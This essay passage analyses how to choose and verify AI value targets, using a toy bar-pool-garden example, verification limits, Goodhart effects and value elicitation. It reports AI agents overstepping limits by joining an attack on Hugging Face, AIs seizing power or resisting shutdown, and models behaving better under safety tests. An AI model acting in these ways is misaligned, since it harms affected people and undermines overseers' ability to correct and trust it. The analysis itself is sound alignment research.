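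The proof can also fail if the agent becomes more capable. Suppose it learns to build a fourth option, an arcade so addictive that Ann and Ben want it at 15, though it would leave all three people with a welfare of 1. Cal wants it at 0. The arcade scores 15(1 − c), where c is Cal's weight. This is the highest score of the four when c is below 0.6, and ties with the pool and the garden when c is 0.6. Every human target now ranks the arcade first or joint first, so the overlap is empty even though nobody has changed their mind about the bar, the pool or the garden.

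Finally, suppose that Ann isn't allergic and there is no arcade, but Cal gets bored with the pool. His want for it falls from 6 to 4, while his welfare there stays the same. If the agent updates the target that gives him a weight of 0.45 with his new wants, the bar scores 5.5 and the pool 5.1, so the agent will replace the pool with a bar. The target is then still human but no longer friendly. If the agent instead keeps the old numbers, it will keep the pool, and the target is still friendly. But it is no longer human, because with Cal's new wants the pool beats the bar only if his weight is above 0.5 and beats the garden only if it is below 0.5. To prove that a target lies in the overlap, we therefore have to specify whether the agent will update it when people's wants change.

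A proof that a target lies in the overlap always depends on moral and empirical premises, as the modest case for overlap did. It shows that the target is both human and friendly if these people count, if they want these things, if this is what is good for them and if pursuing the target has these results. Such a proof is still useful, because a critic who accepts the mathematics has to say which premise she rejects, and some premises are hard to reject. But the proof can't be more certain than its weakest premise, and a small error in a premise can matter a great deal. For example, a target that gives Cal 0.39 instead of 0.41 leads to the bar instead of the pool.

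### A match for every want

Some writers think that no proof could succeed, because alignment with human wants is impossible. A pseudonymous essay from 2024, *Impossibility of Anthropocentric-Alignment*, defines such alignment as a perfect pairing of wants with actions, so that every want has an action that fulfils it. It argues that people can want infinitely many things but that only finitely many actions are possible. For example, someone can want to pick up a ball from the middle of a field before she has thrown it there, but no action will achieve that.

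The argument that possible actions are finite in number contains a mistake. One step depends on the claim that if we remove the smallest member of an ordered set, we can't match what is left one to one with the whole set. But if we remove 1 from the counting numbers, we can still match the whole set with the rest by pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on. The mistake doesn't affect the main point, since people clearly want some things that are impossible.

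The real problem is the definition of alignment. A target needs only to rank the outcomes that the agent can bring about, with acceptable ones at the top. For example, someone might have a preference about every temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, which is infinitely many preferences. A heater with only three settings, for 18, 20 and 22 degrees, can still serve her well by using the one she likes best.

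Suppose Ann most wants the bar, the pool and the garden together, and values this at 1,000, but the plot is too small for all three. Under the target that gives Cal a weight of 0.5 and Ann and Ben 0.25 each, this outcome scores 250. No action can bring it about, so the agent chooses among the other three outcomes and builds the pool. The target is still in the overlap, even though the agent can't give Ann what she most wants.

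A more serious worry in the essay is that an AI system might use up enormous resources pursuing something impossible. If the agent mistakenly believed that digging up the neighbourhood had a 3% chance of making room for all three, digging would have an expected score of 0.03 × 250, or 7.5, which is more than the pool's 6. The prediction in the proof therefore has to cover the agent's mistakes as well as its goals. This is a reason to be careful about what the agent believes, but it doesn't rule out a target that is both human and friendly.

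The essay itself allows for a "benign" failure, in which the AI simply leaves some wishes unfulfilled. It also accepts that we may be able to want what is possible and get AI to do what is both possible and beneficial. The pool is already close to this, since Ann and Ben would have preferred the bar.

### Why no test works for every system

A more serious challenge, from computer science, is that no program can read the code of any AI system and always correctly determine whether the system would behave acceptably. Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then write a system that runs the verifier on the system's own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the verifier would be wrong about that system.

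*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to introduce Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell which do. The theorem covers acceptable behaviour, because some programs only ever print harmless messages and others don't.

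This shows that every verifier gets some system wrong or never gives a verdict on it, but not that there is a system no verifier can handle. Similarly, every student may have an exam question she can't answer, even if each question can be answered by some student. Developers who want to prove something about their own system don't need a verifier that also works on everyone else's.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the work of Gödel and Turing that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI systems. But a laptop is also general, in that it can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can still prove that a particular sorting program will put every list in order. A machine's generality makes it impossible to predict everything it might be set to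 do, but doesn't prevent us from predicting what one well-understood program will do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. So an AI system might behave perfectly even though nobody could prove it from a given set of axioms. But mathematicians still prove new theorems about arithmetic, and Gödel's result doesn't imply that a statement about a particular AI system is unprovable.

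*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives five lines of proof and calls each "sufficient on its own to demonstrate the impossibility of alignment". Großmann cites the work for a narrower result, that in some settings it is extremely hard to compute whether a flexible enough system meets a strict safety requirement. A system can still meet such a requirement even if this is very hard to check.

### What a limited test can still prove

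Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no test for alignment can be sound, be complete and finish in a reasonable time, but that any two of these are possible. A sound test never passes a misaligned system, and a complete test never rejects an aligned one and covers every possible input. A test that passes every system, for example, is quick and never rejects an aligned system, but it also passes misaligned ones.

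A developer who wants to prove something about one system does not need a complete test. If her system passes a sound test, she has her proof, even if the test would reject many other good systems. If her system fails, she can change the design and try again.

One of Agarwal's two arguments concerns computing time. No known method can quickly check every neural network of a standard kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For machines that can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory, Rice's theorem rules out a general method. Agarwal notes that today's chatbots don't strictly belong to this group, because they can take in only so much text and calculate only so precisely. In principle we could try every input, but ten letters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰ different inputs. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million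 years.

The other argument is that a quick test can cover only finitely many inputs, whereas alignment concerns all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "1" if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is no higher than 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they answer differently only for inputs between those two numbers. If all our test inputs lie outside that gap, we can't tell the two systems apart.

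But we could test 0.05, where the aligned system answers "1" and the misaligned one doesn't. In the general version of the argument, Agarwal can place the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems wherever the test inputs leave a gap. If we fix our definition in advance, we know where the boundary is and can test there. We could also read the threshold in the system's code without testing anything. A finite proof can establish a claim about infinitely many inputs, as Agarwal's example of a sorting program shows, even though finite observations alone can't.

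This criticism is less help with real systems, because a large neural network has billions of numbers and nobody knows how to read its goals from them. Agarwal also trained a very small network, with 32 units in its middle layer, to give an output of at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. A sound method of checking could certify this for a region covering 49% of the square, but gave no verdict when the region covered 64% or more. The result doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the missing verdict could come from the method's cautious estimates or from the network breaking the rule somewhere in the square. It does show what a limited guarantee looks like, since the network is certain to obey the rule in the certified region but may break it elsewhere.

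Großmann, who cites Agarwal's results, also accepts that they concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He thinks they make it less likely that a general procedure could certify a system as aligned wherever people use it. That seems right. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, but that doesn't show we will find one for a system we want to build.

### Building a system that we can check

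Building something with a known property is often easier than finding out whether a given thing has it. For example, nobody knows a quick way to factorise every large number on an ordinary computer, but someone who makes a large number by multiplying two primes knows its factors.

Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI. They propose that developers start with components that provably behave well and combine them only in ways that preserve that behavior. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. A computer can easily check whether a program has a certain design. If we have proved that every program with that design behaves well, this check is enough to show that the program does too.

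Their simplest design is a filter. A judge, which is a program that approves or rejects answers, checks everything the system is about to say or do. If it rejects an answer, the system instead gives a harmless one that the judge has already approved. The system's output therefore always satisfies the judge, however bad the answers it generates internally, but it may often be harmless and useless.

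The filter works only if the system always finishes, since the judge can't assess an answer it never receives. Melo and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the article, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that a chatbot that always finishes its answers might still run forever when used in a loop as an agent. They suggest a counter that forces it to stop. A judge that assesses answers one at a time can also miss harm that several answers cause together. Großmann mentions research in which people obtained dangerous information by combining answers that were each safe.

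### Having a target and having a good one

Even a perfect filter shows only that the system satisfies its judge. Melo and colleagues separate the question of whether a system pursues the goal its developers specified from the question of whether that goal captures what people value. They deal mainly with the first question and assume that someone has already written a judge that correctly captures what people value. Agarwal similarly warns that a verified specification has to represent what we actually require.

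If we proved that a machine pursues the target with equal weights, we would know that it will build the bar and keep Cal awake. Proving that the target with Cal's weight at 0.5 lies in the overlap is a separate task. We did it with a few sums, and the result would hold even if computers had never existed. So even if nobody could ever verify what an AI system is pursuing, we might still be able to show which targets are both human and friendly. Someone who wants to be sure that a particular machine will do good needs to prove both that the target lies in the overlap and that the machine pursues it.

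The mathematics of the overlap may also become hard. With three outcomes we can do the sums by hand, but 80 yes-or-no decisions give 2⁸⁰ possible outcomes, and it may be very difficult to find which one scores highest under a given target. This is easier for targets where each decision affects the score separately, because we can then consider the decisions one at a time.

It will probably be easier to prove things about parts of a system than about the whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on guaranteed safety by design, and notes that such guarantees can cover only some of a system's components. One approach it describes is to turn part of what a machine has learned into code that people can verify. In its comparison, a physicist could write a program for the method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not for how she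 recognises her mother. People can also write a program that keeps a pool's water at 28 degrees. Telling whether Ann is happy there, or whether her life is going well, is probably more like recognising one's mother. The parts of a target that matter most for friendliness may therefore be the hardest to state precisely enough to prove anything about.

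## Judging a target without a proof

Most people who propose a target won't have a proof that it is both human and friendly, and even those who do may have a premise slightly wrong. So we need to know how much harm a nearly right target would do. Ordinary evidence may be enough to accept a target if a small error does little harm, but almost no amount of evidence will be enough if a small error ruins everything.

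### Good measures that fail at the extremes

A clinic in a famine might judge its work by how much weight the children it treats gain. That is a good measure there, because heavier children are healthier. But a clinic that raised their weight as far as it could would make them ill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody tries hard to score well on it.

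In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith sets out the version of the law that matters most for a powerful AI. A target may agree closely with what is good across all the outcomes that people can bring about today, but a powerful AI chooses from a far larger set, where the two may no longer agree. If they are completely unrelated there, we should expect the outcome that scores highest on the target to be about as good as one picked at random. A random outcome would be worthless, since almost all ways of arranging matter contain no people.

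Carlsmith notes that this argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. Experiments cited by Großmann provide evidence for a milder effect. Researchers optimised AI systems for a learned measure of quality. As they optimised harder, quality by a more trusted standard first improved and then got worse.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to study targets that leave something out. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximise the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four quantities' squares at 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so she tells the system to maximise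 only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 6, and that none of them can fall below 0:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Where the system ends up | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

The system can do some good at first, because revenue and engagement start so low. But as long as any diversity or well-being is left, it can trade some for more revenue or engagement, so it stops only when both are gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for every target of this kind, if the system settles into a final state, everything the target omits is at its minimum.

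The final total is only slightly lower than the starting one because nothing in the example can fall below 0. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, the loss can be as large as you like. These results rest on several assumptions:

- The designer always prefers more of each feature.
- The features compete, so that at the limit more of one means less of another.
- The system keeps going until it has raised its target as far as it can.
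- Nobody changes the target along the way.
- For the result about unlimited losses, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if each feature matters less and less, or costs more and more, as it grows.

Omissions can be harmless when these assumptions fail. If two brands of a medicine work equally well and cost the same, a target that counts only one brand will drive the other out of production, and no patient will be worse off. So when a target omits something, we should ask whether the target competes with it, how low the omitted thing could fall, and whether anything else could replace it.

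### Is value fragile?

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued more sweepingly that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from ours "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but doesn't object to repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that wanted our favourite feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but he doesn't think every omission would be.

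Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, points out that these small differences are of a special kind, because in all three cases a whole value is missing rather than given slightly too little weight. In the website case, if the target included all four features but gave well-being a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, well-being would end at 4.61 and the others at 5.12 each, for a total of 19.98 out of a possible 20. But if the target left out well-being alone, the total would be 17.3.

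The wrong weight does little harm here because the best outcome shifts only gradually as the weight changes. But when an agent chooses between a few very different outcomes, as with the bar and the pool, a tiny change in weight can make it switch from one to another.

The forum post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* raises the more hopeful possibility that only a few of our values would keep benefiting from more resources as resources grow. If so, a superintelligence with just those few values might give us almost everything we want. The post leaves open whether our values are like this. Even if they are, a value that needs few resources can still be very important. Keeping humanity alive would take a tiny part of one galaxy, but an AI whose target left out human survival might use that part for something else.

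Yudkowsky has since shifted his emphasis. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 essay on the book, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as explaining that the book doesn't press the old thesis very hard because current technology isn't good enough to get that close to the target. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's training methods to give AIs a tangle of strange drives. At least one would probably be impossible to satisfy, so the AI could always get a little more of what it wanted by using more matter and energy.

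Yudkowsky and Soares return to near misses in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. They repeat the example of an AI that has every human value except the love of novelty, but consider it implausible because engineers skilled enough to build it could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. They mainly argue that AIs don't vary along a single scale of niceness. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, and we can't count on it to leave humanity a decent share of the future.

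They also consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count all animals as people and, because nematodes are the most numerous, build a paradise for them. These examples show that many different value functions fit one pleasant phrase, but they are not evidence of how likely an AI is to end up with a bad one.

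In an earlier essay, Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people. Some of his friends would be content with an experience machine, or with repeating the best moment forever. If Yudkowsky is right, their values would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, both approve of giving to charity. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Even one person's values change a little when she reads a book, so someone who took the argument to its limit would trust only her present self with the future.

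Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and thinks many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser. But he asks why the argument should apply to AIs and not to people. One answer is that people would agree after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If the extreme version of the argument is right, almost all of the human region lies outside the friendly region once an agent is powerful enough, so showing that a target is human would be hardly any evidence that it is friendly.

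### What distance can tell us

If we could measure how far a target is from the right value function, we might be able to limit the harm from pursuing it. Suppose U scores outcomes by how good they are for humanity, V is the target, and their scores never differ by more than ε. An agent that pursues V then gets an outcome at most 2ε worse than the best available, because V can overrate the outcome it scores highest by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. If ε is 3 and the best outcome scores 100 on U, the agent's outcome scores at least 94. The same bound holds for gambles, because the average of errors no larger than 3 is also no larger than 3.

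A small average error doesn't give us this guarantee. Suppose there are a million outcomes, all worth between 0 and 100 except one, which is worth −1,000. V scores that one at 200 and all the others correctly. The average error is only 0.0012, and the correlation between U and V is almost perfect. But an agent that maximizes V and can bring about any of the outcomes will choose the one V scores wrongly. A test on randomly chosen cases would almost certainly miss it.

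The guarantee also covers only the outcomes we have compared. If the agent learns to build something new, like the addictive arcade, the largest error may be far bigger than before. Because value functions have no fixed zero or unit, we also have to put U and V on a common scale before subtracting one from the other.

To limit the harm to people, we also have to measure a target's distance from a value function that scores their welfare. Under the target that gives Cal a weight of 0.41, the pool scores 6 and the bar 5.9. Under the target that gives him 0.39, the bar scores 6.1 and the pool 6. The two targets' scores differ by at most 0.2 on any outcome, and by the first target's scores, building the bar instead of the pool loses only 0.1. But Cal's welfare is 2 with the bar and 7 with the pool. A target can therefore be very close to one that is both human and friendly and still not be friendly.

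Anyone who could calculate the largest error exactly would already know U, and could use U as the target instead. In practice, we can make the guarantee more useful by giving the agent fewer options, for example only twenty outcomes, so that people can examine them all.

### Motives that needn't be exactly right

Carlsmith's 2025 essay accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough, it would probably create a nearly worthless world. But he denies that we need to build AIs that pursue goals this way. He points out that even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would have reason to take over the world to achieve them. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist being switched off or to seize power.

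These refusals depend on the kind of action, not its consequences. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses among her other options on other grounds. She doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith thinks a motive of this kind can tolerate more error. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some odd cases. It would still be safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the cases it meets. Similarly, software can recognise cats reliably without having quite our concept of a cat, although it might fail badly if asked for the most catlike picture possible.

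Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from concepts that people have, so by his definition an AI that wanted only paperclips could have a human-like motive. His claim that safe motives needn't be very human-like is therefore not about whether they belong to the human region.

He acknowledges two main difficulties. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. The AI will also abandon a refusal that is too weak when it has enough to gain, while one that is too strong may make it too cautious to be useful. He says relying on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He was about to take a job at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, but says he was speaking only for himself.

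An incident in July 2026 shows that weak refusals are a real problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents recognised that the attack was outside what people intended but took part anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This agent seems to have understood the limits of its task much as a person would, but it didn't give them enough weight. The case weakens Carlsmith's hope that future AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, because agents that disobey can do far more damage than chatbots.

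Even an AI that followed instructions perfectly would not give us a target, because someone would still have to decide what to tell it. But mistakes would do less harm, because people could notice a bad instruction and withdraw it.

### Asking people which values are wiser

Leaving something out of a target can do serious harm, so it is worth asking many people what they care about. They may mention things the designers overlooked. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a method for asking a representative sample of 500 Americans.

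A chatbot interviewed the participants about how an AI should answer three divisive messages, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked them what an AI should pay attention to in answering her, not what they thought about abortion, and summarised the result on a "values card". One person might want the AI to help the girl make her own choice without pushing any agenda, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience who could give her some perspective.

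Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if the person cares about it for more than its usefulness in making the choice. When you pick a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, being able to talk intimately there is a value, while the restaurant being open is only a practical requirement.

Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser for answering a particular message. The resulting "moral graph" records these judgements and shows which values people considered wisest for each message. Most participants (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had decided in advance who the experts were.

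That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, and good evidence about these Americans' considered principles. Participants said they finished with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, so the interview may have uncovered values they already had or helped to create new ones.

The trial provides much less evidence about whether the values are friendly. Participants judged which values were wiser, but nobody checked whether an AI that followed those values would benefit people, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training such an AI for later work. Experience can correct one person's mistake but not one that everybody shares, so if Darwin's imaginary bee-people made a moral graph, they might rate killing one's brothers as very wise.

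Klingefjord and colleagues compare their method with Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 exercise in which people proposed rules for an AI and voted on each other's suggestions. The rules with broad support included that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Two people can vote for the second rule and still disagree about nearly everything the AI should do, so we learn little from the votes about what they value.

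To find out whether a target is friendly, we have to look at how people fare when an AI pursues it. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots was a small example, though it tested a behavior rather than a complete target.

| Evidence | Is the target human? | Is the target friendly? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on proposed rules | Weak evidence, because people may read the same rule differently | Almost none |
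| The moral graph | Good evidence about considered principles on the questions discussed | Some, if people can tell which values are wiser |
| Following users over time | Little, unless researchers also ask what users want | Direct evidence, but only for the kinds of welfare measured |

Tests of this kind can also overstate how well a system behaves. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about testing procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a system will behave in ordinary use if it has learned to treat tests differently.

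### A fair process instead of the right values

People may never agree on which values are right, but they might agree on a fair way of choosing values for AI. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process. They think two common alternatives, making AI follow people's intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when an AI affects many people at once. They also think both give too little weight to the need to justify what an AI does to everyone it affects, including those with very different beliefs about value.

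The philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a well-known way to make a choice fair. People choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI in this way. It notes that the public can examine a principle more easily than a large set of data about particular cases.

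Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to choose between the bar, the pool and the garden without knowing which person they will turn out to be. If they know only how much each person wants each outcome, someone who goes by the average will choose the bar, which averages 6.7 against 6 for the pool. Someone who mainly fears the worst will choose the pool, because they might turn out to be Cal, who doesn't want the bar at all. If they also know how each person would fare, both will choose the pool, which gives everyone a welfare of 7. The result depends on what people know behind the veil and how they feel about risk, so a designer has to settle both beforehand.

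Großmann agrees that fair principles are a more plausible target than a single correct set of values. But he objects that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process, and people disagree about fairness. The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Anna's claim to a dose of medicine is twice as strong as Ben's, we might hold a lottery that gives her a two-thirds chance, but others would give her the dose outright.

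Voting doesn't avoid the problem either. According to CERTAIN's summary, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* distinguishes the argument that democratic procedures produce better results from the argument that they make decisions legitimate. It concludes that such procedures are harder to defend than people usually think, and recommends combining public input with expert judgement and with safeguards against anyone monopolising power or coercing others illegitimately.

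Fair processes can still be useful despite Großmann's reply. People who disagree about values can sometimes agree on a process, just as rival football teams agree on the rules. Someone who loses a fair vote also has a reason to accept the result that she wouldn't have if the winners had imposed it. But a fair process alone doesn't make its result friendly. Many people would consider a vote among Ann, Ben and Cal fair, and the bar would win it by two votes to one. The result is human only if our definition includes whatever such a process produces.

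Konya and co-authors propose the will of humanity as the target. Rousseau distinguished two things this could mean. If it means the sum of what people want, it falls within human values but may not be human-friendly. If it means humanity's common interest, it is human-friendly by definition, but surveys may not be enough to discover it.

### Targets that people can revise

If we can't be sure that a target is right, we can at least try to ensure that people can change it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this can prevent the losses that a fixed target causes. Suppose the website's designer reviews the results regularly and chooses the features that matter most at that moment. She starts with revenue and engagement because they are so low. The system might raise these two by cutting only well-being. Once revenue, engagement and well-being are all at about 4.1, with diversity still at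 7, she can no longer be sure that another step will help, so she stops. The total is then 19.4, close to the best possible 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step of this kind improves things under certain conditions. The system must reduce an omitted feature only when doing so increases a listed one. It must change the world slowly compared with how often the designer reviews it, and it must not interfere with her reviews. She must also notice when well-being falls, although she left it out of the target because it was so hard to measure.

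Alternatively, she could tell the system not to change anything the target doesn't mention. With diversity fixed at 7 and well-being at 6, revenue and engagement could each rise to about 2.7, for a total of 18.5. This improves on the starting total of 15 without any reviews, but the rule is very hard to follow when nobody has a full list of what the target leaves out. Combining the rule with regular reviews gives the best possible outcome in the model.

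Yudkowsky and Soares also consider revision essential. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that whether an AI lets people correct their mistakes matters much more than whether it has exactly the right idea of what they want. Like Carlsmith, they would prefer an AI that accepts correction. They differ from him mainly about whether anyone can build one with current methods, because they expect it to become harder to keep AIs willing to accept correction as they become more capable.

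Whoever has the power to revise a target can also make it worse. If the AI influences what people value, they may come to approve of revisions they would once have rejected. Revision also can't undo every mistake. It could correct an AI that recommended too few kinds of article, but it would come too late if an AI had killed everybody.

### What waiting costs

We could refuse to use any target until we know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that, for a tiny gain on its target, might destroy any amount of a feature the target omits. Switching such a system off at once is the only way to be sure it does no harm, but that also prevents it from doing any good.

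Waiting also gives up benefits. Suppose that launching an AI with a certain target would bring one unit of benefit every year, but a serious mistake would lose all of it for good. Delaying the launch for a year of further study gives up one unit. If we count benefits over the next 1,000 years, the study is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of a serious mistake by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If we count only the next 40 years, it has to lower the risk by about 2.5 points. So people who agree about the risks may still disagree about how long to wait because they care about future generations to different degrees.

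This calculation leaves out two things. If a mistake would also kill people or destroy what they already have, waiting is worthwhile for an even smaller reduction in risk. But waiting may not lower the risk at all if somebody else will launch a worse target in the meantime.

We could at first use a target only for tasks where the main standards of welfare agree and where people could undo any mistake. Helping doctors to stop prescribing antibiotics for colds would probably qualify, since they could easily start prescribing them again. These conditions would exclude planning how many people should be alive in a thousand years.

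### What to ask

Anyone who claims that a target is both human and human-friendly should be able to answer these questions:

1. Whose values make the target human, at what date, and on which reading of "human values"?
2. By which standard is the target good for humanity, and whom does that standard leave out?
3. What does the target omit, and how low could those things fall if a powerful agent pursued it?
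4. What is the worst outcome that the target ranks highly, and who has looked for it?
5. Does the evidence show that people endorse the target, or that they fare better when an AI pursues it?
6. If a fair process produced the target, who decided what counted as fair?
7. Who can revise the target, can they act before the damage is done, and which mistakes could they never undo?
8. What evidence would persuade you that you were wrong?
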